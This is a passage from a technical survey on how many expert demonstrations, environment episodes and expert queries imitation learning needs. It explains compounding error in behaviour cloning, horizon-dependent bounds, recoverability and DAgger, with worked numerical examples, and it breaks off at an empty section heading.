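# How many demonstrations and environment interactions imitation learning needs: dependence on the horizon, and the weaker guarantees under function approximation

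## What is counted: demonstrations, environment episodes and expert queries

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by matching an expert. It trains on recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in them, with no scores attached. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the learner tries out actions and improves by using the numerical reward it receives for each. Imitation is attractive when a task is easier to show than to score. Robotic grasping is one example from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), which also mentions self-driving cars and helicopter flight. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) points out that distillation, in which a small language model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, has the same form as imitation learning.

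Imitation learning needs demonstrations, which take experts time to record, and some methods also need practice runs in the environment or further answers from the expert. The theory is about how many of each a learner needs, and how fast these numbers grow as the task gets longer.

### The decision process

The standard model of a task is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP). Each episode lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h, the environment is in state s_h and the learner picks an action a_h. The environment then returns a reward r_h(s_h, a_h) and moves to a new state s' with probability P_h(s' | s_h, a_h). These probabilities are called the transitions. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action at each step. A tabular MDP has S states and A actions, both finite, and nothing learned about one state carries over to another.

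A policy π is a rule for acting: π_h(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s at step h. The return of a policy is the total reward it expects to collect in an episode:

J(π) = E[ r_1(s_1, a_1) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) ].

Two value functions break the return down by state. V_h^π(s) is the reward that π expects from step h to the end, starting in state s. Q_h^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the action at step h is a, whatever π would have done, and π takes over afterwards. The Bellman equation ties them together, with V set to zero after the last step:

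Q_h^π(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[ V_{h+1}^π(s') ].

If π is the expert, the difference between two Q values in the same state measures how much a single wrong action worsens the result when the expert chooses every later action.

Occupancy is the other way to describe a policy. Write d_h^π(s, a) for the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The return is then a weighted sum of rewards:

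J(π) = Σ d_h^π(s, a) · r_h(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions.

Two policies with the same occupancy therefore earn the same return under every reward function, so a learner may be able to do as well as the expert without ever observing the reward.

The measure of success is the imitation gap, J(π_E) − J(π), where π_E is the expert's policy, π is the learned policy, and J is a policy's expected return under the true reward, which is hidden from the learner. A typical theorem guarantees a gap of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The expert need not be optimal. Foster and colleagues allow it to be any policy, so the gap can be negative.

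### What the learner may use

Theorems about imitation differ first of all in what they let the learner do.

| Access | What the learner can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | Study N recorded expert episodes | N demonstrations |
| Known transitions | Also compute the occupancy of any policy | N demonstrations, plus an exact model of the environment |
| Environment episodes | Also run its own policies, seeing states but no rewards and no expert actions | N demonstrations and K episodes |
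| Expert queries | Run its own policies and ask what the expert would do in the states it reaches | Episodes, and up to H expert answers in each |

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, formally define three of these settings, called "no-interaction", "known-transition" and "active". In the active setting, the learner starts without demonstrations. It gets N episodes and can ask for the expert's full distribution over actions at each state it visits. DAgger is the best-known method that uses such queries. The setting with environment episodes is the usual one in experiments, because a simulator is often available when its transition probabilities are not. For this setting, Xu, Li and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions* (2023), name two quantities separately: expert sample complexity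 is the number of demonstrations, and interaction complexity is the number of episodes the learner runs. An episode in a simulator may take only a little computing time, while each demonstration takes up a person or an expensive model.

Papers use "online" imitation in different senses. Foster and colleagues use it for learning with expert queries, while Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use it for running episodes without further help from the expert. Papers also count in different units. Rajaraman and colleagues count whole episodes in the active setting, whereas Viano and colleagues count single expert answers, of which a fully labelled episode contains H.

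Some related settings give the learner even more information. With value feedback, it observes the expert's Q values as well as the expert's actions, and in reinforcement learning with expert advice, it observes the rewards. Bounds for these settings do not carry over to a learner that observes neither Q values nor rewards.

### Behaviour cloning and adversarial imitation

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning on the demonstrations to predict the expert's action from the state. In a tabular MDP, the learner copies the observed frequencies of the expert's actions at every state and step that appears in the demonstrations. Elsewhere it has no information and can, for instance, choose uniformly at random. With larger models, the learner minimises a prediction error, commonly the logarithmic loss, over the demonstrated state-action pairs. Behaviour cloning needs no environment episodes or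 expert queries, but it can perform poorly in states missing from the demonstrations, which the learner may reach through its own mistakes.

Adversarial imitation works on occupancies instead. It solves

min over π, max over r, of J_r(π_E) − J_r(π),

where J_r is the return under a candidate reward function r. The inner step looks for the reward under which the expert most outperforms the learner, and the outer step changes the policy to close that difference. Since the expert's occupancy is unknown, the demonstrations supply an estimate of it. If the candidates include every function with values between −1 and 1, the inner maximum is just the summed absolute difference between the two occupancies. The outer step is a reinforcement learning problem with an invented reward, and to solve it the learner must know where its actions lead. Hence adversarial methods need either known transitions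 or environment episodes.

### From a gap to a number of demonstrations

The running example is a small task with 20 states, 2 actions and a horizon of 100. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so returns can reach 100, and the target is an imitation gap of 1, or one per cent of the largest possible return. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a test problem of this size, with horizons from 100 to 2,000.

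Most theorems bound the gap after N demonstrations, and a sample complexity is the same bound solved for N. Suppose the target is a gap of at most ε. If the bound is C/N, then N = C/ε demonstrations are enough, and if it is C/√N, then N = C²/ε² are enough. Cutting the target from ten per cent of the return to one per cent therefore multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 100.

Solving for N also squares everything in C, including the horizon. For tabular problems, Rajaraman and colleagues showed that cloning a deterministic expert has an expected gap of order SH²/N, while the 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues gives a worst-case gap of H√(S/N) for an adversarial method with known transitions. The first gap is quadratic in H and the second is linear, but the number of demonstrations is quadratic in H for both, at SH²/ε for cloning and SH²/ε² for the adversarial method. At the running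 example's target of 1, both bounds give 200,000 demonstrations. At a looser target of 10, the cloning bound gives 20,000 and the adversarial bound 2,000, while at a target of 0.1, the cloning bound gives 2 million and the adversarial bound 20 million. A claim that a method is "linear in the horizon" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it describes the gap or the number of demonstrations.

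### Policy classes and their size

Most real problems have too many states to list in a table, so the learner usually searches a policy class Π, such as all the policies that a certain network can represent. Theorists often start with a finite class and measure its size by log|Π|, the natural logarithm of the number of policies in it.

The logarithm comes from a short argument. Suppose the expert and all the candidates are deterministic, and call a candidate bad if it disagrees with the expert at one or more steps in at least a fraction p of the expert's episodes. A bad candidate agrees with all N demonstrations with probability at most (1 − p)^N, which is below e^(−pN). There are at most |Π| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them agrees with all the demonstrations is at most |Π|e^(−pN). Setting this bound equal to δ gives p = log(|Π|/δ)/N. Doubling the number of candidates adds only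 log 2 to the numerator. For infinite classes, |Π| is replaced by a covering number, which is the number of functions needed to come within a small distance of every function in the class.

The argument also assumes realizability, meaning that the expert is among the candidates. Otherwise every candidate could fail, however many demonstrations there are. Realizability holds automatically in a tabular problem if Π contains all policies, but it is a real restriction elsewhere. Other methods assume realizability for functions other than the policy. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, assume that their class of reward functions contains the true reward, and Viano and colleagues assume a class that contains the expert's Q function.

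### Why published bounds for one method disagree

A table in the 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues lists behaviour cloning as needing H³ log(max|Π_h|)/ε² demonstrations, where Π_h is the set of policies available at step h. A 2025 table by Li and colleagues lists log|Π|/ε for deterministic experts, with no factor of H. Both entries cite Foster and colleagues. They differ because the two tables follow different conventions, not because either is wrong.

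**Reward scale.** Older work mostly uses dense reward, with up to 1 at every step and up to H in total. Li and colleagues cap the total at 1, and Foster and colleagues cap it at a general R. Replacing ε with Hε converts a dense-reward formula to one for a total of at most 1, because a gap of ε on the capped scale is a gap of Hε on the dense one. The formula for tabular cloning changes from SH²/ε to SH/ε. In the running example, the target of 1 becomes 0.01, and the answer is still 200,000.

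This substitution does not cover every task with a capped total reward. Dividing dense rewards by H leaves at most 1/H at each step, while a cap on the total also allows all the reward to come at the end. In reinforcement learning, Li, Wang and Yang (2021) note in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* that moving a result from evenly spread rewards to a capped total usually adds factors of H. In one case the leading term grows from SA/ε² to SAH²/ε². A bound converted by substitution therefore holds for evenly spread rewards but needs a separate proof for other rewards. Li and colleagues mark the converted entries in their 2025 table with an asterisk. Foster and colleagues prove their bounds for any R, so those bounds need no separate proof.

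**Policies that change over time.** A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step, while a time-dependent policy may use a different rule at each. A tabular learner must therefore learn actions for SH state-step pairs instead of S states. With 2 actions, 20 states and H = 100, there are 2^20 deterministic stationary policies (log|Π| = 13.9) and 2^2000 deterministic time-dependent ones (log|Π| = 1,386). Time-dependent policies can also achieve higher returns. Li, Wang and Yang describe a task where staying put earns 1/H per step and leaving earns 1 once, with nothing afterwards. The best policy stays until the last step and then leaves, for a return of 2 − 1/H. A deterministic stationary policy must either always stay or leave at once, and earns 1 both ways. Neural network policies usually share one set of parameters across all steps, so the rule can vary with the step without the policy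 class growing with H.

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner needs to see that action only once, but if the expert randomises, the learner has to estimate how often it takes each action, and the error of those estimates shrinks like 1/√N. For dense reward, Foster and colleagues obtain gaps of order H log|Π|/N for deterministic experts and H√(log|Π|/N) for stochastic ones. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites the same two rates as the current state of knowledge.

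These three conventions explain the disagreement. In the table below, L is the log-size of the policy class for a single step, which is 13.9 in the running example. The rows for stochastic experts assume a class of the same size.

| Expert | Policy class | Dense reward | Total reward at most 1 | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Stationary | HL/ε | L/ε | 1,400 |
| Deterministic | Separate rule per step | H²L/ε | HL/ε | 140,000 |
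| Stochastic | Stationary | H²L/ε² | L/ε² | 140,000 |
| Stochastic | Separate rule per step | H³L/ε² | HL/ε² | 14 million |

The formula with H³ is at the bottom of the dense-reward column, and the formula without H is at the top of the column beside it. The number of demonstrations differs between these two cases by a factor of H², or 10,000, entirely because of the expert and the policy class. The reward scale changes the formulas but not the last column.

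The numbers in the table show only scaling, because published bounds usually drop constants and logarithmic factors, which can be large. Foster and colleagues do state the constant for the first row, where the gap is at most 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N. With R = 100 and a failure probability of 5%, this bound gives about 14,000 demonstrations instead of the table's 1,400. Comparisons between two rows, or between two horizons in one row, are more trustworthy than any single entry.

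Some theorems bound the expected gap, averaged over all the datasets the expert might have produced, and others bound the gap with high probability for the one dataset at hand. For deterministic experts, the two kinds of bound differ little. Rajaraman and colleagues prove both for cloning, and the high-probability version only adds a term of order √S·H² log(H/δ)/N. For stochastic experts, the two can look contradictory. The same paper gives an expected gap of order SH² log(N)/N in tabular problems, but Foster and colleagues construct tasks with three states and two actions where any learner has a gap of order H/√N with probability at least one in eight.

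A single decision shows how both can be true. Suppose the expert picks the rewarded action half the time. A learner that copies the observed frequency from N demonstrations will be off by roughly 1/√N, too high about as often as too low. When the frequency is too high, the learner beats the expert and the gap is negative, so the average gap is zero even though a typical gap is not. This cancellation is possible only if the expert can be beaten, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* describes the 1/√N rate as unavoidable if the expert may be suboptimal. The high-probability bound matters more to anyone who trains one policy from one dataset.

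### Two meanings of "horizon-free"

Xu and colleagues (2022) study a setting with dense rewards, where returns can reach H, and show that the expected gap between the expert's return and the learner's is still at most of order min{1, √(S/N)}. The gap is measured in absolute reward, so the bound is the same for a task of 2,000 steps as for one of 100. The result holds for one adversarial method, with known transitions, on a special class of problems in which a wrong action leads permanently to a bad state, as when a walking robot falls over.

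The other meaning comes from reinforcement learning. Jiang and Agarwal (2018), in *Open Problem*, asked whether long horizons make learning harder once certain technical assumptions about rewards are set aside. Li, Wang and Yang showed that in tabular problems with total reward at most 1, the number of episodes need not grow with H if the number of states and actions and the accuracy are fixed. Foster and colleagues, and later Li, Zhou and Zhang, use the term in this sense for imitation learning. Under this meaning, the loss stays constant as a share of the achievable return. On the dense scale, L/ε becomes HL/ε, so the dependence on H returns.

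Suppose the running example grows from 100 steps to 200 while the number of demonstrations stays the same. Under a bound of the first kind, the gap stays near 1, which is now half a per cent of the maximum. A bound of the second kind lets the gap grow from 1 to 2, which is still one per cent. The two kinds of bound are easy to mix up. Li, Zhou and Zhang's table lists the 2022 result as S/ε², on the scale where total reward is at most 1. This matches the worst-case gap H√(S/N) after conversion to that scale. The horizon-free gap √(S/N) would instead give S/(H²ε²), which is smaller by a factor of 10,000 at a horizon of 100.

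## Why cloning in a tabular problem can cost the square of the horizon

Behaviour cloning is supervised learning, but its losses can grow with the square of the horizon, an effect known as compounding error. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) explained why the usual supervised guarantee fails here. That guarantee assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, in which case a classifier that errs on one input in a thousand should make about H/1000 mistakes in an episode of H steps. But a cloned policy's own actions determine which states it meets next, and after one wrong action it may reach states that no demonstration contains. In machine translation, where cloning is called "teacher forcing", the same problem is called exposure bias.

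### From an error rate to an imitation gap

Suppose the expert is deterministic and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Let e_h be the probability that the learner would choose a different action from the expert at step h, in a state that the expert itself has reached. The average of e_1, …, e_H is the error rate e, which supervised learning tries to make small. Ross and Bagnell's theorem converts it into an imitation gap:

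J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ min(H, H²e).

The lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) reproduce the proof, which separates the episodes in which the learner has already made a mistake from those in which it has not.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner takes exactly the actions the expert would take. It therefore reaches any given state without a mistake at most as often as the expert reaches that state, and the probability that the first mistake happens at step h is at most e_h.
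2. A first mistake at step h can cost at most the reward of that step and all later ones, which is H − h + 1.
3. The gap is therefore at most the sum of (H − h + 1)·e_h over all steps. Replacing each bracket by H gives H(e_1 + … + e_H), which equals H²e.

One factor of H is the number of steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other is the most it can lose from that mistake. With a horizon of 100 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the learner goes wrong in at most 10% of episodes and loses at most 100 in each, so the gap is at most 10. To guarantee a gap of at most 1, the error rate must fall to one in ten thousand. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum in the third step of the argument is eH(H + 1)/2, which is about half as large but still quadratic in H.

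Sokolov also gives a three-state problem where the gap is exactly H²e. The expert starts in s_0, takes action a_1, arrives in s_1 and stays there by taking a_2 at every later step. It never visits s_2, though it would take a_1 there. The learner chooses a_1 in s_0 with probability 1 − eH and a_2 everywhere else. Along the expert's path it can only err at the first step, with probability eH, so its error rate averaged over H steps is e. When it errs, it ends up in s_2, repeats a_2, and loses one unit of reward at every step. The expected loss is eH · H = H²e. The learner's errors along the expert's path all fall on the first step, where a mistake loses the most reward, so the factor of one half from evenly spread errors does not appear.

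Errors can also compound when recovery is possible. In another of Sokolov's examples, a program labels a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous label as an input. The correct label is the same throughout, and at each position the program switches away from its previous label with probability e. A second error would return it to the correct label, but this takes a long time when e is small. The expected number of wrong labels is close to eH(H + 1)/2 when eH is small and close to H/2 when eH is large. For 100 labels and an error rate of one in a thousand, Sokolov's formula gives 4.7 wrong labels, compared with 0.1 if errors did not carry over.

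These examples fix the learner's error rate in advance, so they don't show how many demonstrations a sensible learner needs. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, cloning has a gap of zero after a single demonstration. The three-state problem shows why. One demonstration contains the right action for s_0 and for s_1, and a learner that copies both never reaches s_2. Whether the number of demonstrations needed really grows with the square of the horizon depends on how large e is after N demonstrations.

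### The states that no demonstration visited

In a tabular problem with a deterministic expert, cloning copies the expert's action wherever the demonstrations show it. At step h, it can be wrong only in states that no demonstration visited at that step. Its error rate at step h is therefore at most the probability that the expert is in one of those states at that step, which statisticians call the missing mass.

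Take one state, which the expert visits at step h with probability x. All N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − x)^N, so on average it adds at most x(1 − x)^N to the error rate. This is how the sum works out for N = 1,000:

| How often the expert visits the state at this step | Chance that all 1,000 demonstrations miss it | Most it adds to the error rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 10 | Below 10⁻⁴⁵ | Practically zero |
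| 1 episode in 1,000 | 37% | 0.00037 |
| 1 episode in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.000001 |

Common states are almost certain to appear in the data, while extremely rare ones hardly matter because the learner will seldom meet them either. The worst states are those that the expert visits about once in N episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues show that x(1 − x)^N is never more than 4/(9N), whatever the value of x. With S states, the expected missing mass at each step is at most 4S/(9N), and the same bound holds for the average error rate e. Substituting it into Ross and Bagnell's theorem gives

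expected gap ≤ min(H, (4/9)·SH²/N).

The bound does not depend on the number of actions, because seeing a deterministic expert act once in a state is enough to learn what it does there. An earlier bound for a method called FAIL was of order √(SAH⁵/N), but FAIL solves a harder problem, in which the demonstrations show states but not actions.

In the running example, the formula SH²/ε gave 200,000 demonstrations for a target gap of 1. Keeping the constant 4/9 reduces this to about 89,000. Doubling the horizon quadruples the number of demonstrations if the target stays at 1, but only doubles it if the target also doubles, so that it remains one per cent of the largest possible return.

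The version for a single dataset relies on the missing mass rarely rising far above its average. The constants in this version are much worse, at least in small problems. With a failure probability of 5%, the proof bounds the error rate in the running example by about 111/N, where 9/N is the average and the rest is an allowance for an unlucky dataset. That bound would require 1.1 million demonstrations. Much of the allowance may come from the proof technique, which applies a general inequality separately to each of the 100 steps.

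### Experts that randomise

When the expert randomises, one visit to a state is no longer enough to determine the expert's behaviour there. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by replacing the error rate with the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between the expert's action probabilities and the learner's. Their proof uses a chain of hybrid policies, each of which follows the expert up to some step and the learner from then on. Two neighbouring hybrids differ at a single step and both follow the expert before it, so swapping them changes the return by at most H times the distance at that step. The H swaps together change the return by at most H² times the average distance.

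The extended theorem is correct but gives a poor bound on the number of demonstrations. Estimated action probabilities approach the true ones slowly, with an error of order √(A/N) even with only one state. With two actions and a horizon of 100, H²√(A/N) falls to 1 only after 200 million demonstrations.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove a far better bound on the expected gap without requiring the estimated frequencies to be accurate. Their estimator, MIMIC-EMP, is ordinary tabular cloning that picks actions uniformly at random where it has no data. Its expected gap is at most of order SH² log(N)/N.

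It starts from an imaginary table. For every state and step, the table holds an endless list of actions, drawn in advance from the expert's distribution. Whenever a demonstration reaches that state at that step, the expert takes the next unused action from the list. Demonstrations produced in this way have the same distribution as ordinary ones. Now consider two policies:

- The first policy plays the first action on the list if some demonstration has revealed it, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. Averaged over datasets, it earns the same return as MIMIC-EMP. An episode visits each state at most once per step, so it draws only one action from each list, and the first recorded action is as representative as one picked at random from the record.
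- The second policy plays the first action on every list, including the lists that the learner has never seen. Averaged over tables, it earns exactly the expert's return, because every action it takes is a fresh draw from the expert's distribution.

The two policies behave identically until they reach a state that is missing from the data, so the expected gap is at most H times the probability that the second policy reaches such a state. Because the second policy and the demonstrations use the same table, the proof cannot multiply the probability of visiting a state by the probability of having missed it, as it does for deterministic experts. It uses the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at most log(N)/N. Adding up over S states and H steps gives SH log(N)/N, and multiplying by H gives the bound, SH² log(N)/N.

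If we ignore constants, the running example now needs about 3 million demonstrations, compared with 200,000 for a deterministic expert. The logarithm accounts for the whole difference. The bound covers only the expected gap, so the slower 1/√N rate still applies to a single dataset. The 1/N rate also relies on the tabular setting and does not extend to general policy classes.

### A problem that defeats every learner

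Rajaraman and colleagues construct a family of problems on which every learner, not only cloning, has an expected gap of at least order min(H, SH²/N), so the quadratic dependence on the horizon does not come from cloning using demonstrations wastefully.

Each problem has S states, one bad state b and S − 1 good ones. At the start of an episode, the environment draws a good state at random. S − 2 of the good states are rare, with probability 1/(N + 1) each, and one common state has the remaining probability. In every good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1, and the environment then draws the next state from the starting distribution. Any other action earns nothing and leads to b, where the learner stays and earns nothing until the episode ends. The expert never makes a mistake, so it always earns a total of H.

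The expert's action is chosen independently and uniformly at random for each good state and each step. A learner that does badly on average over these random experts must do badly on at least one of them. Because of this averaging, the result applies to every learner, not just to cloning.

After N demonstrations, a learner knows the right action at a given step only for states that the data include at that step. In any other state, all the actions remain equally likely to be right, and more computation cannot improve on a guess. The demonstrations all miss a particular rare state at a particular step with a probability of more than 36%, so the expected missing mass at each step is of order S/N. The learner therefore has a probability of order SH/N of meeting an unfamiliar state in the first half of the episode (or a constant probability, if SH exceeds N). With two actions, it guesses wrong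 half the time, and a wrong guess loses at least about H/2. Multiplying these together gives SH²/N again.

The running example has 18 rare states and two actions, so the probability of a wrong guess is about 3.3/N at each step. The sum of H − h + 1 over all 100 steps is 5,050, so the expected gap is about 16,700/N. Therefore, no method can guarantee an expected gap of 1 on every problem of this size with fewer than roughly 17,000 demonstrations, and cloning can guarantee it with 89,000. The figure of 200,000 has the right dependence on S, H and ε, but it is between about 2 and 12 times the number needed in the worst case.

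The lower bound also covers stochastic experts, since a deterministic expert is a special case. MIMIC-EMP is therefore optimal for the expected gap, up to the log N factor.

### Why questions to the expert do not help here

Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods that train over several episodes of interaction and gradually move from executing the expert's policy to the learned one. DAgger relies on expert queries. Such methods may plausibly avoid the quadratic dependence on the horizon, since they collect data where the learner goes wrong.

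DAgger cannot improve on cloning in the worst case, even though its learner may ask for the expert's action at every state it visits. In the hard problem, a learner that follows the expert's answer moves to another good state and can ask again. If it takes any other action, it lands in b for the rest of the episode, where the expert's answers reveal nothing about the good states. The learner therefore gets the most information by following the expert for the whole episode, which produces an ordinary demonstration. After N episodes, it has no more information than a learner given N recorded demonstrations, so the same lower bound applies.

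If the learner knew the transitions, this problem would be trivial, because it could find the expert's action in any good state by checking which action does not lead to b. For tabular problems in general, Rajaraman and colleagues show that knowing the transitions reduces the factor H² in the gap to at most H^(3/2) when the expert is deterministic.

### What makes the problem so hard

The quadratic cost depends on three features of the construction, and many real tasks lack at least one of them.

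The expert's policy is time-dependent, so each demonstration gives only one observation of each step's rule. If the expert instead used the same rule at every step, each demonstration of the hard problem would contain H observations of that rule. The missing mass would then fall from order S/N to order S/(NH), even if the rare states were made rarer to suit the larger amount of data. The gap would be of order SH/N, and the running example would need about 2,000 demonstrations instead of 200,000. This agrees with the earlier bound by Foster and colleagues for stationary policies, which is also linear in the horizon under dense rewards.

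The rare states have probability 1/(N + 1), so the problem changes with the size of the dataset, and larger datasets are paired with rarer states. In a fixed task, the state probabilities do not depend on N. Suppose that at every step the expert is equally likely to be in any of the 20 states. At a given step, each state is missing from all N demonstrations with probability 0.95^N, which is also the expected missing mass at that step. After 180 demonstrations it is below one in ten thousand, and Ross and Bagnell's theorem guarantees an expected gap of less than 1, even if the expert's rule changes at every step and mistakes are permanent. The worst case is relevant to tasks with many kinds of unusual situations, such as driving, where new recordings keep including states that earlier ones missed.

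Finally, the learner cannot recover from a mistake. Suppose b lasted only one step, after which the environment drew a new good state. The learner would then lose at most two units of reward from a wrong guess, instead of all the remaining reward, and the gap would again be of order SH/N. In the running example, cloning would need fewer than 700 demonstrations to reach a gap of 1 with this change, compared with 17,000 in the original problem. The benefit of expert queries also depends on recoverability, which is how much reward one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterwards.

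## Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Expert queries are useful only if the expert can repair the learner's mistakes. If Q^E is the expert's Q function, the recoverability parameter μ is formally

μ = max over h, s and a of [ Q_h^E(s, π_E(s)) − Q_h^E(s, a) ].

Under dense reward, μ lies between 0 and H. The maximum covers every state, including those the expert would never reach by itself.

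Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends in its lane. If a wrong turn takes it out of the lane and an expert who takes over steers it back one step later, the mistake loses one unit of reward, so μ = 1. Now suppose a walking robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, and a fall ends the episode. A wrong action at the first step can lose the entire return, so μ = H, although the same fall near the end would lose almost no reward.

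Many tasks lie in between, because the effect of a mistake fades gradually. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that μ stays constant if the expert soon returns to the states it would have visited anyway. If half of the effect disappears at each step, the losses add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, however long the episode is. The learner never sees the rewards, so it cannot calculate μ, but it doesn't need μ to run the algorithm.

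### How DAgger collects its data

The same paper introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task for a few episodes, and the learner trains on them by ordinary cloning.
2. The learner runs its current policy. For every state it visits, the expert gives the action it would have taken there, but the learner's own actions decide where the episode goes.
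3. The learner adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and retrains on the whole collection.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Early policies can be so poor that they visit many states a better policy would never reach. An optional variant therefore lets the expert choose a share of the actions during data collection, and this share shrinks towards zero. In tests on the video game Super Mario Bros., halving the share at each iteration gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, against 2,980 for the simple form.

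Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track the kart can fall off. A human expert supplied the correct steering, and each iteration added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. The cloned controller did not improve with more expert laps, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. After 15 iterations, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off. In the Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings did not show what to do right next to one.

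*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares training on the expert's states with training on the learner's, using the same number of labels for each. With 26,373 labels, cloning the expert's own episodes succeeded in 66.7% of robotics trials, while DAgger, which uses labels on states the learner has visited, succeeded in 87.8%. With 111,555 labels, cloning reached only 78.8% and DAgger reached 90.7%.

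### Why recoverability replaces a factor of H

The theory behind these results rests on the performance difference lemma, which Viano and colleagues trace to work by Howard (1960) and by Kakade and Langford (2002). It states that

J(π_E) − J(π) = Σ_h E[ Q_h^E(s_h, π_E(s_h)) − Q_h^E(s_h, a_h) ],

where the states s_h and actions a_h come from running the learner's policy π.

The proof reverses the chain of hybrid policies used earlier for stochastic experts. Hybrid k follows the learner for the first k steps and the expert afterwards, so hybrid 0 is the expert and hybrid H is the learner. Hybrids h − 1 and h both follow the learner before step h, so they have the same state distribution at step h. There, hybrid h − 1 takes the expert's action and hybrid h takes the learner's, and both follow the expert for the rest of the episode. The difference between their returns is the h-th term of the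 sum, and adding up these differences over all h gives the lemma.

For a deterministic expert, a term is zero if the two actions agree and at most μ if they disagree. Let e' be the learner's error rate on the states that it reaches itself, averaged over the steps. Then

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μHe'.

With H = 100, μ = 1 and an error rate of 0.001, the gap is at most 0.1. For a cloned policy with the same error rate on the expert's states, Ross and Bagnell's theorem guarantees only that the gap is at most 10.

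Cloning cannot benefit from a small μ in this way. Its error rate is measured on the expert's states, so the hybrids have to follow the expert first and then the learner. The learner therefore finishes the episode after each mistake, and it may not know how to recover even if the expert would. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) illustrates this with three small problems. Cloning can lose on the order of H²e even when the expert could recover in one step. DAgger loses on the order of kHe when the expert needs k steps to recover, and every method can lose H²e when recovery is impossible.

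### How small the error rate gets

Ross and colleagues' original guarantee compares DAgger with the single policy in the class that has the lowest error rate, ε*, over all the states collected during training. After on the order of μH iterations (ignoring logarithms), at least one of DAgger's policies has a gap of at most μHε* plus a constant. This assumes unlimited episodes in each iteration; with a fixed number, their proof requires on the order of μ²H² iterations. The guarantee does not bound ε*, which may stay well above zero if the policy class cannot represent the expert.

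If the class does contain the expert, counting the remaining candidates gives an explicit rate. Suppose all the candidates are deterministic, and the learner treats each step h as a separate problem:

- At step h of each episode, the learner draws a candidate at random from those that agree with all the expert's earlier answers for that step, and takes its action.
- Let p_i be the share of these candidates that are wrong about the state reached in episode i. This is also the probability that the learner errs there.
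- The expert's answer eliminates the wrong candidates, so the number left is multiplied by 1 − p_i.
- The expert's own policy always survives. After n episodes, the product of all the factors 1 − p_i is therefore at least 1/|Π|.

Since p_i is never more than −log(1 − p_i), the sum p_1 + … + p_n is at most log|Π|. The average error at each step is then at most log|Π|/n. Multiplying by μ and adding up the H steps gives an expected gap of at most

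μH log|Π|/n

for a policy picked at random from the n that the learner used. Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this order for DAgger and compare it with the classical bound for cloning, which under dense reward is H² log|Π|/n.

DAgger improves the dependence on the horizon from quadratic to linear only if μ does not grow with H. For the robot whose fall ends the episode, DAgger's bound is quadratic too. Summaries of DAgger often omit this condition, including the one in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), where a teacher model labels the states that a student model visits.

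### The separation in tabular problems

Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, compare learning with and without expert queries in tabular problems with deterministic experts. With n episodes of queries, their learner has an average error rate of order S/n on its own states, so its expected gap is of order μSH/n. Without queries, any learner can have a gap of order SH²/N after N demonstrations, even if μ = 1. In the running example with μ = 1, a target gap of 1 takes about 2,000 annotated episodes, compared with 200,000 demonstrations without queries.

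The lower bound for learners without queries uses the hard problem from the previous section, with one added action that leads from the bad state b back to the good states. The expert knows this action, but no demonstration shows it because the expert never visits b. If there are at least H actions, a learner that has to guess will probably spend much of the episode in b. A learner that can query the expert only needs to reach b and ask which action to take.

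The running example has only two actions, fewer than the H required, so a learner that guessed at random would leave b after two steps on average. To trap it, the problem would need several bad states in a row. Suppose there are six, a wrong action in any of them leads back to the first, and the right action is drawn independently for each step. Guessing right six times in a row takes 126 steps on average, which is longer than the episode. The expert would need six steps to get out, so μ would be 7 and the learner with queries would need about 14,000 episodes. The factor of 100 between the two methods is therefore a little too large for a problem with two actions.

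This is consistent with the 2020 result by Rajaraman and colleagues that queries cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. In their problem, b is permanent, so μ is of order H and μSH/n becomes SH²/n. The 2021 paper uses the same problem to show that μSH/n is the best possible order with queries. It multiplies every reward by μ/H, so even a permanent mistake lowers the return by at most μ. This also limits the total return to μ, so the scaled problem is a poor model of a driver who can steer back. But the variant from the previous section in which b lasts a single step keeps the full rewards, and its gap is also of order SH/n.

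### Counting answers instead of episodes

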